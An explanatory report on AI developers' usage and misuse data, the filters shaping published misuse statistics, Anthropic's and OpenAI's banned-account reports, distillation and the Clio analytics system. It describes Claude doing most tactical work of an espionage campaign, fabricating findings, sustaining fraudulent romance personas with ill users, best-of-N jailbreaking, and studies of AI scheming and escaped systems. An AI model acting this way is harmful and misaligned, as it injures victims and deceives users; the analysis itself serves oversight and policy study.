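# AI developers' control of usage and misuse data, and what regulators can learn from it

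## Who can see how deployed AI is used

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run in data centres, not on users' own devices, so the company operating the service can keep a copy of every message and reply. Together, these copies form the most detailed record of what people do with AI, from homework and computer code to fraud, malware and conversations with people in crisis. Governments, universities and newspapers have no comparable record and learn how AI is used largely from what the companies choose to publish.

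*Usage data* are records of what people and programs ask an AI system to do and what it returns, along with account and traffic details. *Misuse data* are the usage data on activity that breaks the developer's rules or the law, plus investigators' notes. A *developer* is a company that trains a model and usually also runs it for users, which is why it holds these data. In January 2024 Brookings, a think tank in Washington, argued in a commentary that only the companies had the data needed for a broad picture of use. Reporting mandates for government agencies and regulated industries would miss private individuals, and surveys would miss malicious users and people too embarrassed to answer honestly.

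### What the records contain

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives a fairly full list of the data the company holds on users of its consumer services. Account records include a name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. OpenAI also collects prompts, uploaded files, images, audio, video, and data from any outside service the user has connected. Its technical data include the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser, device identifiers, the time of each request and an approximate location. Outside security and safety partners supply further information. An investigator can learn much more by combining these fields than from any one alone, for example that five accounts under five names pay with the same card.

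When a model works as an agent, using other software to carry out a task in several steps, the record can also include its tool calls, such as web searches, file edits and commands. The company also adds its own labels to the record. It uses a classifier, a model that sorts conversations automatically, to flag those that look like violations, and the flag affects how long the company keeps the data. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a consumer deletes it, but it can keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to keep material from banned accounts after the user deletes it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of six American developers' privacy policies, found that all six appeared to keep some chat data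 indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

### What everyone else sees

A business that buys Claude for its employees can see a lot about how they use it, but nothing about how anyone else does. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes an interface for audits and legal discovery, the Compliance API, through which a customer's security team can retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity, each tied to a verified user and a time. For software that the customer has built on Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the model, the Compliance API returns administrative events but no prompt text, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, so the customer has to keep its own logs. The developer can sometimes tell whether a person probing one customer's system is trying the same thing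 at other firms, but no customer can.

Researchers mostly study AI use from outside the companies that develop it, and several have acknowledged how little they can see from there. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) compares four ways of monitoring agents: public code for agent tools, scraped news and job advertisements, interviews and surveys, and the providers' own usage data. Public code is easy to collect but reveals little about who uses the tools. Provider data can link accounts to groups of users and to regions, if the company shares it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) studies posts on the social network X in which users reported deceptive behaviour by AI systems. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that nobody can determine how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data.

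Incident catalogues have a related problem, in that their counts depend on who publishes. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, a single independent research site supplies the most records, and vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often than others. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about open sources in *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on interviews with 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They write that publicly shared transcripts and network traffic already give outsiders some evidence, but that many of the most telling traces, such as developers' API logs, are proprietary.

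A regulator has legal powers that a researcher lacks, but it still has to know what to ask for. OpenAI may pass a person's data to the authorities when the law requires it, or when the company determines that someone has broken its terms or the law. Such a disclosure can give the police a file on one user, but a ministry cannot learn from it how many such users there are.

### Where the developer's own view stops

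Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that after release the developer can no longer monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of usage there by late 2025. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, so this figure can't be generalised to AI use as a whole. Whoever hosted those models still handled the requests and could see how the models were used. The records become too scattered for anyone to collect only when people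 run models on their own hardware.

Cloud resellers make it harder to tell who can see usage data, even for closed models. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from Anthropic. For Anthropic's strongest models, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* specifies that prompts and outputs retained on Amazon's Bedrock service stay in Amazon's cloud, and those retained on Google's platform stay in Google's.

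Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing a request. Anthropic still stores the results of its safety classifiers in these cases. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want such agreements, but some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, each of which may look like noise on its own, in the hope that one will get past the safeguards.

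In June 2026 Anthropic therefore began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform. Business customers objected, and by September the company was backing away from the requirement, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. That headline slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers while the company builds a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a different design, in which automated checks look for patterns across related requests but show OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert. The exception is suspected images of child sexual abuse, which the company keeps for manual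 review. If the design works, it could stop more misuse than today's request-by-request checks, but OpenAI would have less information to share about the misuse it stopped.

However much data a company retains, its records cover only what happens in the chat. A developer can see that somebody asked for a persuasive email about an unpaid invoice, but not whether that person sent it, to whom, or whether anyone paid. The victim, the bank or the police hold that information. Tse and colleagues note in passing that providers of all closed models can monitor usage of their interface but have only a narrow view of actual downstream use. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya write that the firms that build applications generate data on deployment, but privacy rules and competition may keep them from sharing it with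 the model's developer.

### From all use to a published finding

Most public knowledge of AI use comes from what developers choose to publish. In threat-intelligence reports, developers describe malicious users they found and banned. Usage analytics are automated analyses that group large numbers of conversations into categories and give aggregate counts. Economic-use indexes, which developers update periodically, break down usage by occupation, task and place.

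Before a case of misuse can appear in such a publication, it has to get through a series of filters. Taking each filter as the share that gets through out of the cases that passed the one before,

published cases = all cases × share reaching this developer × share retained × share detected × share investigated × share published.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt 10,000 AI-assisted frauds. Half go through one developer, which retains 80% of the data, detects a quarter of the cases it retains, investigates a fifth of those and publishes a quarter of what it investigates. Its report then describes 50 cases. If the developer doubles its detection rate, the next report describes 100, although the number of attempted frauds has not changed. A reader who sees only these reports cannot work out that there were 10,000 attempts. Each step also tends to let some kinds of case through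 more easily than others, which statisticians call selection bias.

A developer sees only the misuse that happens on its own systems, and anyone who expects to be caught there has a reason to use a downloaded model or a competitor that monitors less closely. The cases a developer finds therefore probably overrepresent careless people and those who wanted the best model enough to risk being caught. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open models takes considerable computing power and expertise, so switching to those models is an option mainly for well-resourced groups, which are the ones a regulator would most like to hear about. Because the developer competes for traffic, it also has little reason to study what happens on other companies' systems unless the comparison makes its own look good.

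The customers most likely to negotiate zero data retention handle health, financial or other confidential data, so records are thinnest in the sectors that interest regulators most. Commercial pressure leads developers to keep less data, as the episode of summer 2026 showed, while the wish to train models and catch abusers leads them to keep more. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes ordinary API requests within 30 days but can keep those it needs to enforce its rules. After a month, the suspicious material may remain, but the total number of requests, needed to turn a count of cases into a rate, is lost unless someone recorded it.

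*Detection.* Developers train classifiers to find particular kinds of abuse, so a new kind may pass as ordinary use for months. Classifiers also check zero-retention traffic as it passes, so this filter can come before the previous one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, tried to build an index of incidents partly from company disclosures and found that companies that invest more in detection surface more violations. A high count can therefore be a sign of diligence, and careful companies are penalized if regulators or journalists read it as a sign of danger. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) warns that reporting misuse statistics may create an incentive to detect less. But companies also have reasons to detect abuse, because leaving it alone leads to stolen computing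 time, angry customers and lawsuits.

People have to investigate what automated systems flag, and few people do this work. At Anthropic, only a small set of approved reviewers can read the retained conversations of business customers, typically after an automated flag. Reviewers presumably spend their time on the most serious cases and on those where an outside tip gives them a lead. That would make them more likely to investigate well-organised operations that other security teams already follow than a lone user with an ordinary grudge. Investigations are expensive, and the company may later have to answer for what it learns. They also show the company how people get around its safeguards, which is very useful to it.

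Developers have reasons to publish what they know about misuse. A report on a banned group warns other companies, may deter imitators, and helps the publisher look vigilant to lawmakers. These reasons favour publishing cases with a clear wrongdoer and a successful ban. A company has less to gain from describing a user it failed to detect for a year. Pratt and Tanjaya observe that trade secrets and the prospect of legal or market scrutiny also discourage disclosure. A better reason to withhold details of misuse is that they can teach the next attacker.

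*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. Usage data and the effects of models on the economy were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index used new indicators and added companies, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they once made public. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little benefit in an excellent one.

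Usage analytics and economic-use indices avoid some of these filters. They can draw on ordinary conversations, so nobody has to detect or investigate anything first, and they provide a rough denominator. They still depend on which users the developer has, which data it may keep and analyse, and which results it is willing to publish.

### Why the timing matters

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that AI regulators now face. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers and lists proprietary information as one cause.

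Developers often release AI in steps, first to a few users and then to more, arguing that society can learn along the way. This helps a regulator only if the evidence from one step arrives before the next step. Anthropic designated new generations of its most capable models on June 9, August 31 and November 9, 2026. A regulator relying on a report every six months would have first read about the June models after the November ones had come out.

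### The proposal for government monitoring

Much of the present debate goes back to a 2024 position paper by Stein and colleagues. They argued that governments had focused mostly on testing models before release, and that such tests cannot fully predict what happens once millions of people use a model in their work. They recommended that governments collect and link information on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Usage data might show, for instance, that employers across an industry screen job applications with the same few systems. A bias in one of those systems would shut out the same applicants at every employer using it, a pattern no single employer could notice.

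The paper bases this approach on other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines after approval and can add a warning or withdraw a product, and boards that investigate transport accidents have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. The paper lists figures that a government could request immediately, including the volume of use by sector and region, the intended purpose of requests, and the number of refused requests and closed accounts. It notes a drawback for nearly every one. Figures by sector may reveal gaps in the market to competitors, and users who know that they are sharing their chats are not a representative sample. Voluntary cooperation is quick and flexible, but the most willing companies supply most of the evidence. Compelling companies to share data solves that problem, but it requires legislation and officials who know what to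 ask for.

Stein and colleagues make a much stronger case that governments lack data on how AI is used than that governments would know what to do with it. The comparison with medicines is the weaker part of their argument. A drug has a short list of approved uses and a patient whose doctor can report a side effect, while a general-purpose model has neither. They admit that it is hard to say what counts as an AI incident, and they leave open how well the different methods of monitoring would work.

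The idea has since entered regulations and standards in altered form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adopts the paper's three categories of information almost unchanged, and notes that both the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a risk-management profile from NIST, the American standards institute, call for monitoring after release. But according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the major regulations and standards typically assign primary responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy the systems, using the operational data they already have. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether the new duties take effect when real harm occurs.

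Public information has also grown, but unevenly. In 2025 Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that developers of closed models shared usage data, with Anthropic as an early exception. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found that the leading ones had made significant progress and that the public had more information on AI usage than ever. The prevalence of harms was still unknown. Partnership on AI also observed that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which may leave regulators better informed but keep the companies' figures from outside researchers who could check them.

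## Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on banned accounts

OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since February 2024, and Anthropic since March 2025. The reports consist mostly of case studies, and every case has passed through all the filters between misuse and publication.

### How a ban becomes a case study

An investigation often starts with an automated flag. In May 2026 a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application about modifying a dangerous virus. The applicants planned to do the work at a military institute, so investigators looked further and found an unauthorised platform through which dozens of life scientists were using Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this case and many others, some of which began with a tip. A group that tracks Russia's Wagner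 mercenaries alerted Anthropic to a propagandist in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about fake grassroots posting in Kenya. Anthropic's staff can also look for suspicious patterns with Clio, its system for summarising conversations in aggregate.

Investigators then search for related accounts and try to work out who is behind them. They use language, working hours, registration details and material on the open web, but the users' own words are often the best evidence. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location from Anthropic but named their employers while chatting with Claude. Such evidence can be unreliable because people boast and pad the reports they write for their bosses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) takes its figures for one romance scam in Cambodia from the scammers' own messages, and OpenAI warned that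 it could not verify them. Both companies grade or qualify their attributions. Anthropic had high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence campaign, but only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an attempt to recruit informants in Syria. Readers cannot check these grades because they never see the account data.

After banning the accounts, the company usually gives other firms technical indicators, such as internet addresses and domain names, and informs the authorities when it thinks this is appropriate. Bans do not always keep users out. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days, and one person producing fake news in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts.

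Finally, the companies choose what to publish. Most bans never become a case study, and the public learned only after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account. For influence campaigns, both companies rate the reach of published cases on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed on a single platform, and higher categories mean it reached wider audiences. Outsiders can check reach more easily than any other part of a report, because the posts are often public.

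### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic published its most detailed report so far on September 10, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so the number of cases in each area doesn't show how common that kind of misuse is. The report has nine influence operations, six weapons projects and one fraud case, although fraud is surely more common than weapons development.

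In one case, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do the engineering for a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the software, but the platform kept running because it uses locally installed models on the agency's own machines. A table of banned accounts would count this case as one account, regardless of how many people the platform monitors.

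In the fraud case, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, all played by Claude, in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic could give unusually precise figures because the deception took place inside Claude's own conversations. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud was visible only when many exchanges were examined together. Anthropic admits that Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange the company sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness. It does not estimate how much money the victims lost.

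In a third case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Despite this volume, most of the articles that investigators identified drew little response from real readers, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two. Anthropic could not establish who had paid for the campaign.

In all these areas, the users worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, the company found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It credits the stronger safeguards on those models. One biology case supports this explanation, because classifiers on newer models had limited a researcher working on bird flu to two old, weak models. But the general public has no access to Mythos, so fewer people could misuse it. Anthropic could also report only the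 misuse it detected, and users skilled enough to get past the strongest safeguards may be skilled enough to avoid detection.

Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts it banned, the number its systems flagged, or an estimate of how much they missed. The biology section has the closest thing to a denominator. Investigators searched 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is more useful to a regulator than any single case because it covers both worrying and harmless projects within a defined group and period. Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 were worrying, only that some had notable potential for harm.

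The report does include failures. In one case linked to Chinese state security, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic's safeguards also let through many of the requests that two Iranian units used to build surveillance software. The report can only include failures that Anthropic later discovered, but the company could estimate how many it has missed by having testers pose as offenders and counting how many its systems catch.

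For most cases, Anthropic also does not publish both the date when the misuse began and the date of the ban, so outsiders cannot work out how long the users went undetected. Some cases took about a year to become public. Anthropic observed coordinated posting by the French network on September 11, 2025, a day short of a year before the report appeared. The public waited about as long to learn that a Russian state-media editor had spread claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election. Other companies and the authorities may have heard much earlier.

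### The espionage campaign of 2025

The case that drew the most criticism appeared in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed an operation against roughly 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to the company, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

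This percentage is imprecise because Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but did not define a unit of work. In one sequence it describes, Claude was active for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the time was between 86% (one hour against ten minutes) and 99% (four hours against two minutes). Its share of the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal would be far lower. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

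Many security specialists were unimpressed. Some called the account "made up" and others thought it overstated, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations tell whether the same intruder has broken into their systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on the University of Melbourne's website, contrasted this with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had recently released detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". An Ars Technica article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, questioned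 whether the attacks were as autonomous as claimed and noted that few of the 30 targets were breached. It also reported that many researchers compared AI to older hacking toolkits, which were useful but did not make attackers much more dangerous.

The complaint about indicators is the strongest of these. Outsiders had no way to test whether Anthropic was right, although this does not show that it was wrong. The company had notified affected organisations and the authorities, who could compare its account with their own logs, but it named none of them. The low success rate is a weaker objection, because an attack can be automated and still fail.

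Anthropic's later publications address part of the criticism. In June 2026 its staff analysed the group again and added that it had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. This analysis used the same company's records, so it is not independent confirmation. The September 2026 report published indicators for many of its new cases. One of these, a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, also has some outside support, since Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July. The 2025 disclosure contained no comparable evidence from another company.

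### A study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies show that something happened, but not how common it is. To give a broader view, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They summarised what the user of each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Because the score is a sum, an account can score high without any known victim.

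The most common activity was writing malware, which 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used Claude to do. The wider category of building tools and other capabilities for attacks covers 574 accounts (69%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

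The 67.3% applies only to the 832 accounts, not to Claude's users, hackers in general, or all the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues describe the 832 as "just a subset" of those banned accounts, selected because there was enough detail to match the activity to the catalogue. Somebody who spends weeks developing malicious software leaves more detail than somebody who asks for one deceptive email, so the selection probably raised the share of malware writers. Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one actor, although a single person can run dozens.

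Unequal detection can distort such shares even more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 crude and 100 skilled offenders use a model, and that the company catches and bans 50% of the crude ones and 5% of the skilled ones. Skilled offenders then make up about 1% of the banned accounts (5 of 455), although they are 10% of the offenders. If the company later catches 15% of the skilled offenders and nothing else changes, their share of the bans rises to about 3% (15 of 465). The company could truthfully announce that this share had nearly tripled, even though the number of skilled offenders using the model had not changed.

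Similar arithmetic gives a rough test of whether better detection could explain the rise in risk scores. There were about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half of the study, and about 1.28 in the second. If the true mix of offenders stayed the same, Anthropic's chance of catching and including a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, must have grown by a factor of about two and a half. That is a large change for half a year, but it is possible, because the company improved its cyber classifiers after the espionage campaign near the start of the second half. The authors concede that better detection may have contributed. They also observed more requests for work inside networks that the user had already entered, which suggests a real change in behaviour. Scores may also have risen because Claude became more useful to the same kind of people, since the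 model's contribution counts towards the score.

The study supports the claim that malicious users use Claude at every stage of an attack, and it gives defenders an idea of what this group asked for most. It doesn't show that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, as it claims, because that would require totals over time. The telecoms company Verizon nevertheless included some of the results in the 2026 edition of its annual report on data breaches.

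### OpenAI's calmer picture

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a month before the espionage disclosure, reports that the company had exposed more than 40 networks since February 2024. Criminals and state-linked groups were adding AI to methods they already used, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. The models refused openly malicious requests. Much of what the users obtained, such as a translation or a change to some code, was innocuous by itself and became harmful only through how they used it.

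OpenAI also stressed that many groups used several companies' models. For example, it found that a group it had banned the year before was behind an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed. In a rare comparison of good and bad use, OpenAI reported in the same document that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers were using it to run them. It did not publish the two counts behind this ratio. Even if the ratio is correct, ChatGPT may still assist more fraud than it prevents, because one scammer can reach hundreds of people.

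The summary page for OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), repeats that malicious users combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The report's most revealing case is a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user asked for help with a status report, from which OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other documents described a nationwide effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI found online posts that matched some of the claims, including the use of a rare hashtag, but almost nobody had responded to them. OpenAI had seen documents about the campaign but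 very little of its content.

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI published shorter and more frequent reports, each covering one or two operations. In August it described romance and investment fraud run from the Cambodian town of Poipet (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). Later that month it reported on Russian accounts promoting a think tank. Some researchers told Fortune that the think tank had falsely listed them as affiliates (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

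In October, OpenAI reported a Russian campaign in Latin America that it placed in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of the published material was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The campaign with the widest reach in OpenAI's series therefore got much of its content from people rather than AI.

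Several things could explain why Anthropic's reports are more alarming. One is publication dates, but these explain little of the contrast in autumn 2025, when the two companies published within weeks of each other. They matter more for 2026, because Anthropic's September report covers newer and more capable models. OpenAI's February report describes scams, influence campaigns and attempts to target individuals but no break-ins to computer networks, so the two companies' 2026 reports can hardly be compared on break-ins.

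The two companies' reports also cover different products. In the study by Guru and colleagues, four fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, an agent that can write and run software. OpenAI's cyber cases of October 2025 involved ChatGPT accounts, and the company noted that its models had not run any of one Russian-speaking developer's malicious tools. An agent's records can show the attack itself, not just a request for code. This is probably the most important real difference between the two sets of reports, and it should shrink as OpenAI's customers start using agents too.

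Detection must play a part too, but neither company has published the rates that would allow outsiders to correct for it.

Much of the contrast between the reports arises because the companies ask different questions. OpenAI asks whether a model gave its users something they could not have obtained elsewhere. Anthropic asks how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A group that uses AI to target 50 organisations instead of 5 with familiar methods has gained nothing by OpenAI's standard but a great deal by Anthropic's. The companies' underlying observations differ less than their headline conclusions. Anthropic also writes that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely novel technique, that most of the influence content drew little or no authentic engagement, and that some groups used competitors' models alongside Claude. OpenAI's question is more relevant to a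 regulator deciding whether to restrict a model, because it bears on whether the restriction would stop anything. A regulator who has to prepare hospitals and ministries for more attacks needs to know how much AI adds to the attacks' speed, scale and depth.

### What the companies gain by publishing

Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and it hopes to help other developers and governments recognise threats. OpenAI likewise wants the industry and the public to be better able to identify and avoid them. The exchange of leads between the two companies shows that this sometimes works. Anthropic adds that AI developers now see things that even governments do not, such as early plans for risky biological research. To its knowledge, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

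Such reports may also serve as advertising. An account of spies who needed Claude to break into government agencies implies that Claude is very capable, and Anthropic ended its 2025 report by arguing that the same abilities make the model crucial for defence. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude invented results and kept flirting with lonely people who had told it they were ill, which a company interested only in promotion would probably have left out. These admissions make the individual cases more believable, though they don't show that the published cases are representative.

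Policy interests are easier to trace. In its section on biology, Anthropic concludes that safe access to powerful models requires checking who the users are and retaining some of their data. The company published this while it was retreating from its 30-day retention rule. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, but the evidence partly supports it, because the platform for life scientists had used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

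OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is a more doubtful case. It describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced posts blaming data centres for high electricity bills, and OpenAI connected the other to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI had a direct interest in both subjects, because it depends on new data centres and was a target of the false claims. It rated the activity Category One, found little or no engagement with most of the posts, and acknowledged that the debate about data centres was legitimate. It still gave the campaigns a full report, in which it called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. The facts may all be right, but readers could easily conclude that opposition to data centres is largely Chinese propaganda, and the report offers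 no evidence that it is.

### Distillation, where the company is the injured party

Distillation is a normal technique when a developer uses it on its own models or has permission. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without authorisation. Since a first disclosure in February 2026, Anthropic has attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories based in China and published traffic figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so the last column of the table gives rough daily averages.

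| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

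These counts are more reliable than most figures in threat-intelligence reports because a company can count the requests that reach its own servers. It can be less sure which laboratory sent the requests and whether the answers improved a rival model. Anthropic cannot see inside Alibaba's training runs, but it has some indirect evidence because several laboratories asked Claude to help build or run their training systems. SenseTime, for instance, used Claude to write the distillation software and monitor the training.

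In these cases Anthropic is victim, investigator and competitor at once. It loses business if a cheaper model copies Claude's abilities, and it benefits if governments act against the companies it names. Earlier in the same week, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI had accused Chinese AI companies of a systematic effort to distil American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). The Next Web noted that Beijing rejected the agencies' claims. The agencies' advisory gives Anthropic's account some support, but Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, so both accusations may rest partly on the same records. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI then disclosed a distillation campaign against its own models, involving more than 15,000 accounts.

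In the distillation cases, Anthropic also received conversations from people who had never chosen its service. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Moonshot also presented the answers to its users as the work of its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. Another was handling data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic examined the material closely enough to publish descriptions of it, and does not know whether Moonshot ever told its customers where their requests had gone.

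### Developers that publish little

Regular reports on the misuse of a company's own AI models come mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has long published reports on influence campaigns, but these cover fake accounts on its social networks, not misuse of its AI models. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not known for any comparable series.

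## Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations in aggregate

Usage analytics start from ordinary conversations, not from suspicious accounts. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", since renamed Anthropic Insights. The *Clio* paper (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's method in detail and includes most of the prompts.

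Anthropic gives several reasons why a company can hold millions of conversations and still know little about them: reading them is intrusive, some of the material distresses reviewers, and no team could keep up with the volume. With Clio, Claude reads the conversations, and Anthropic's analysts see only clusters of similar conversations, each with a title, a short description and a size. Anthropic also built its Economic Index on Clio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

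### From one conversation to a cluster

Suppose a woman who runs a bakery in a small Portuguese town asks Claude, in Portuguese, to help her reply to her landlord, who wants to raise the shop's rent. She pastes in the landlord's letter, which includes both their names and the address.

A conversation first has to enter Clio's sample. For its main study, Anthropic drew one million conversations at random from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai in October 2024. For some other studies, it sampled individual replies by Claude and kept one copy of each conversation they came from, so a conversation with 20 replies was about ten times as likely to be included as one with two. Analysts can also narrow the sample by having Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Before the 2024 US election, for example, Claude picked out conversations that had anything to do with American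 politics.

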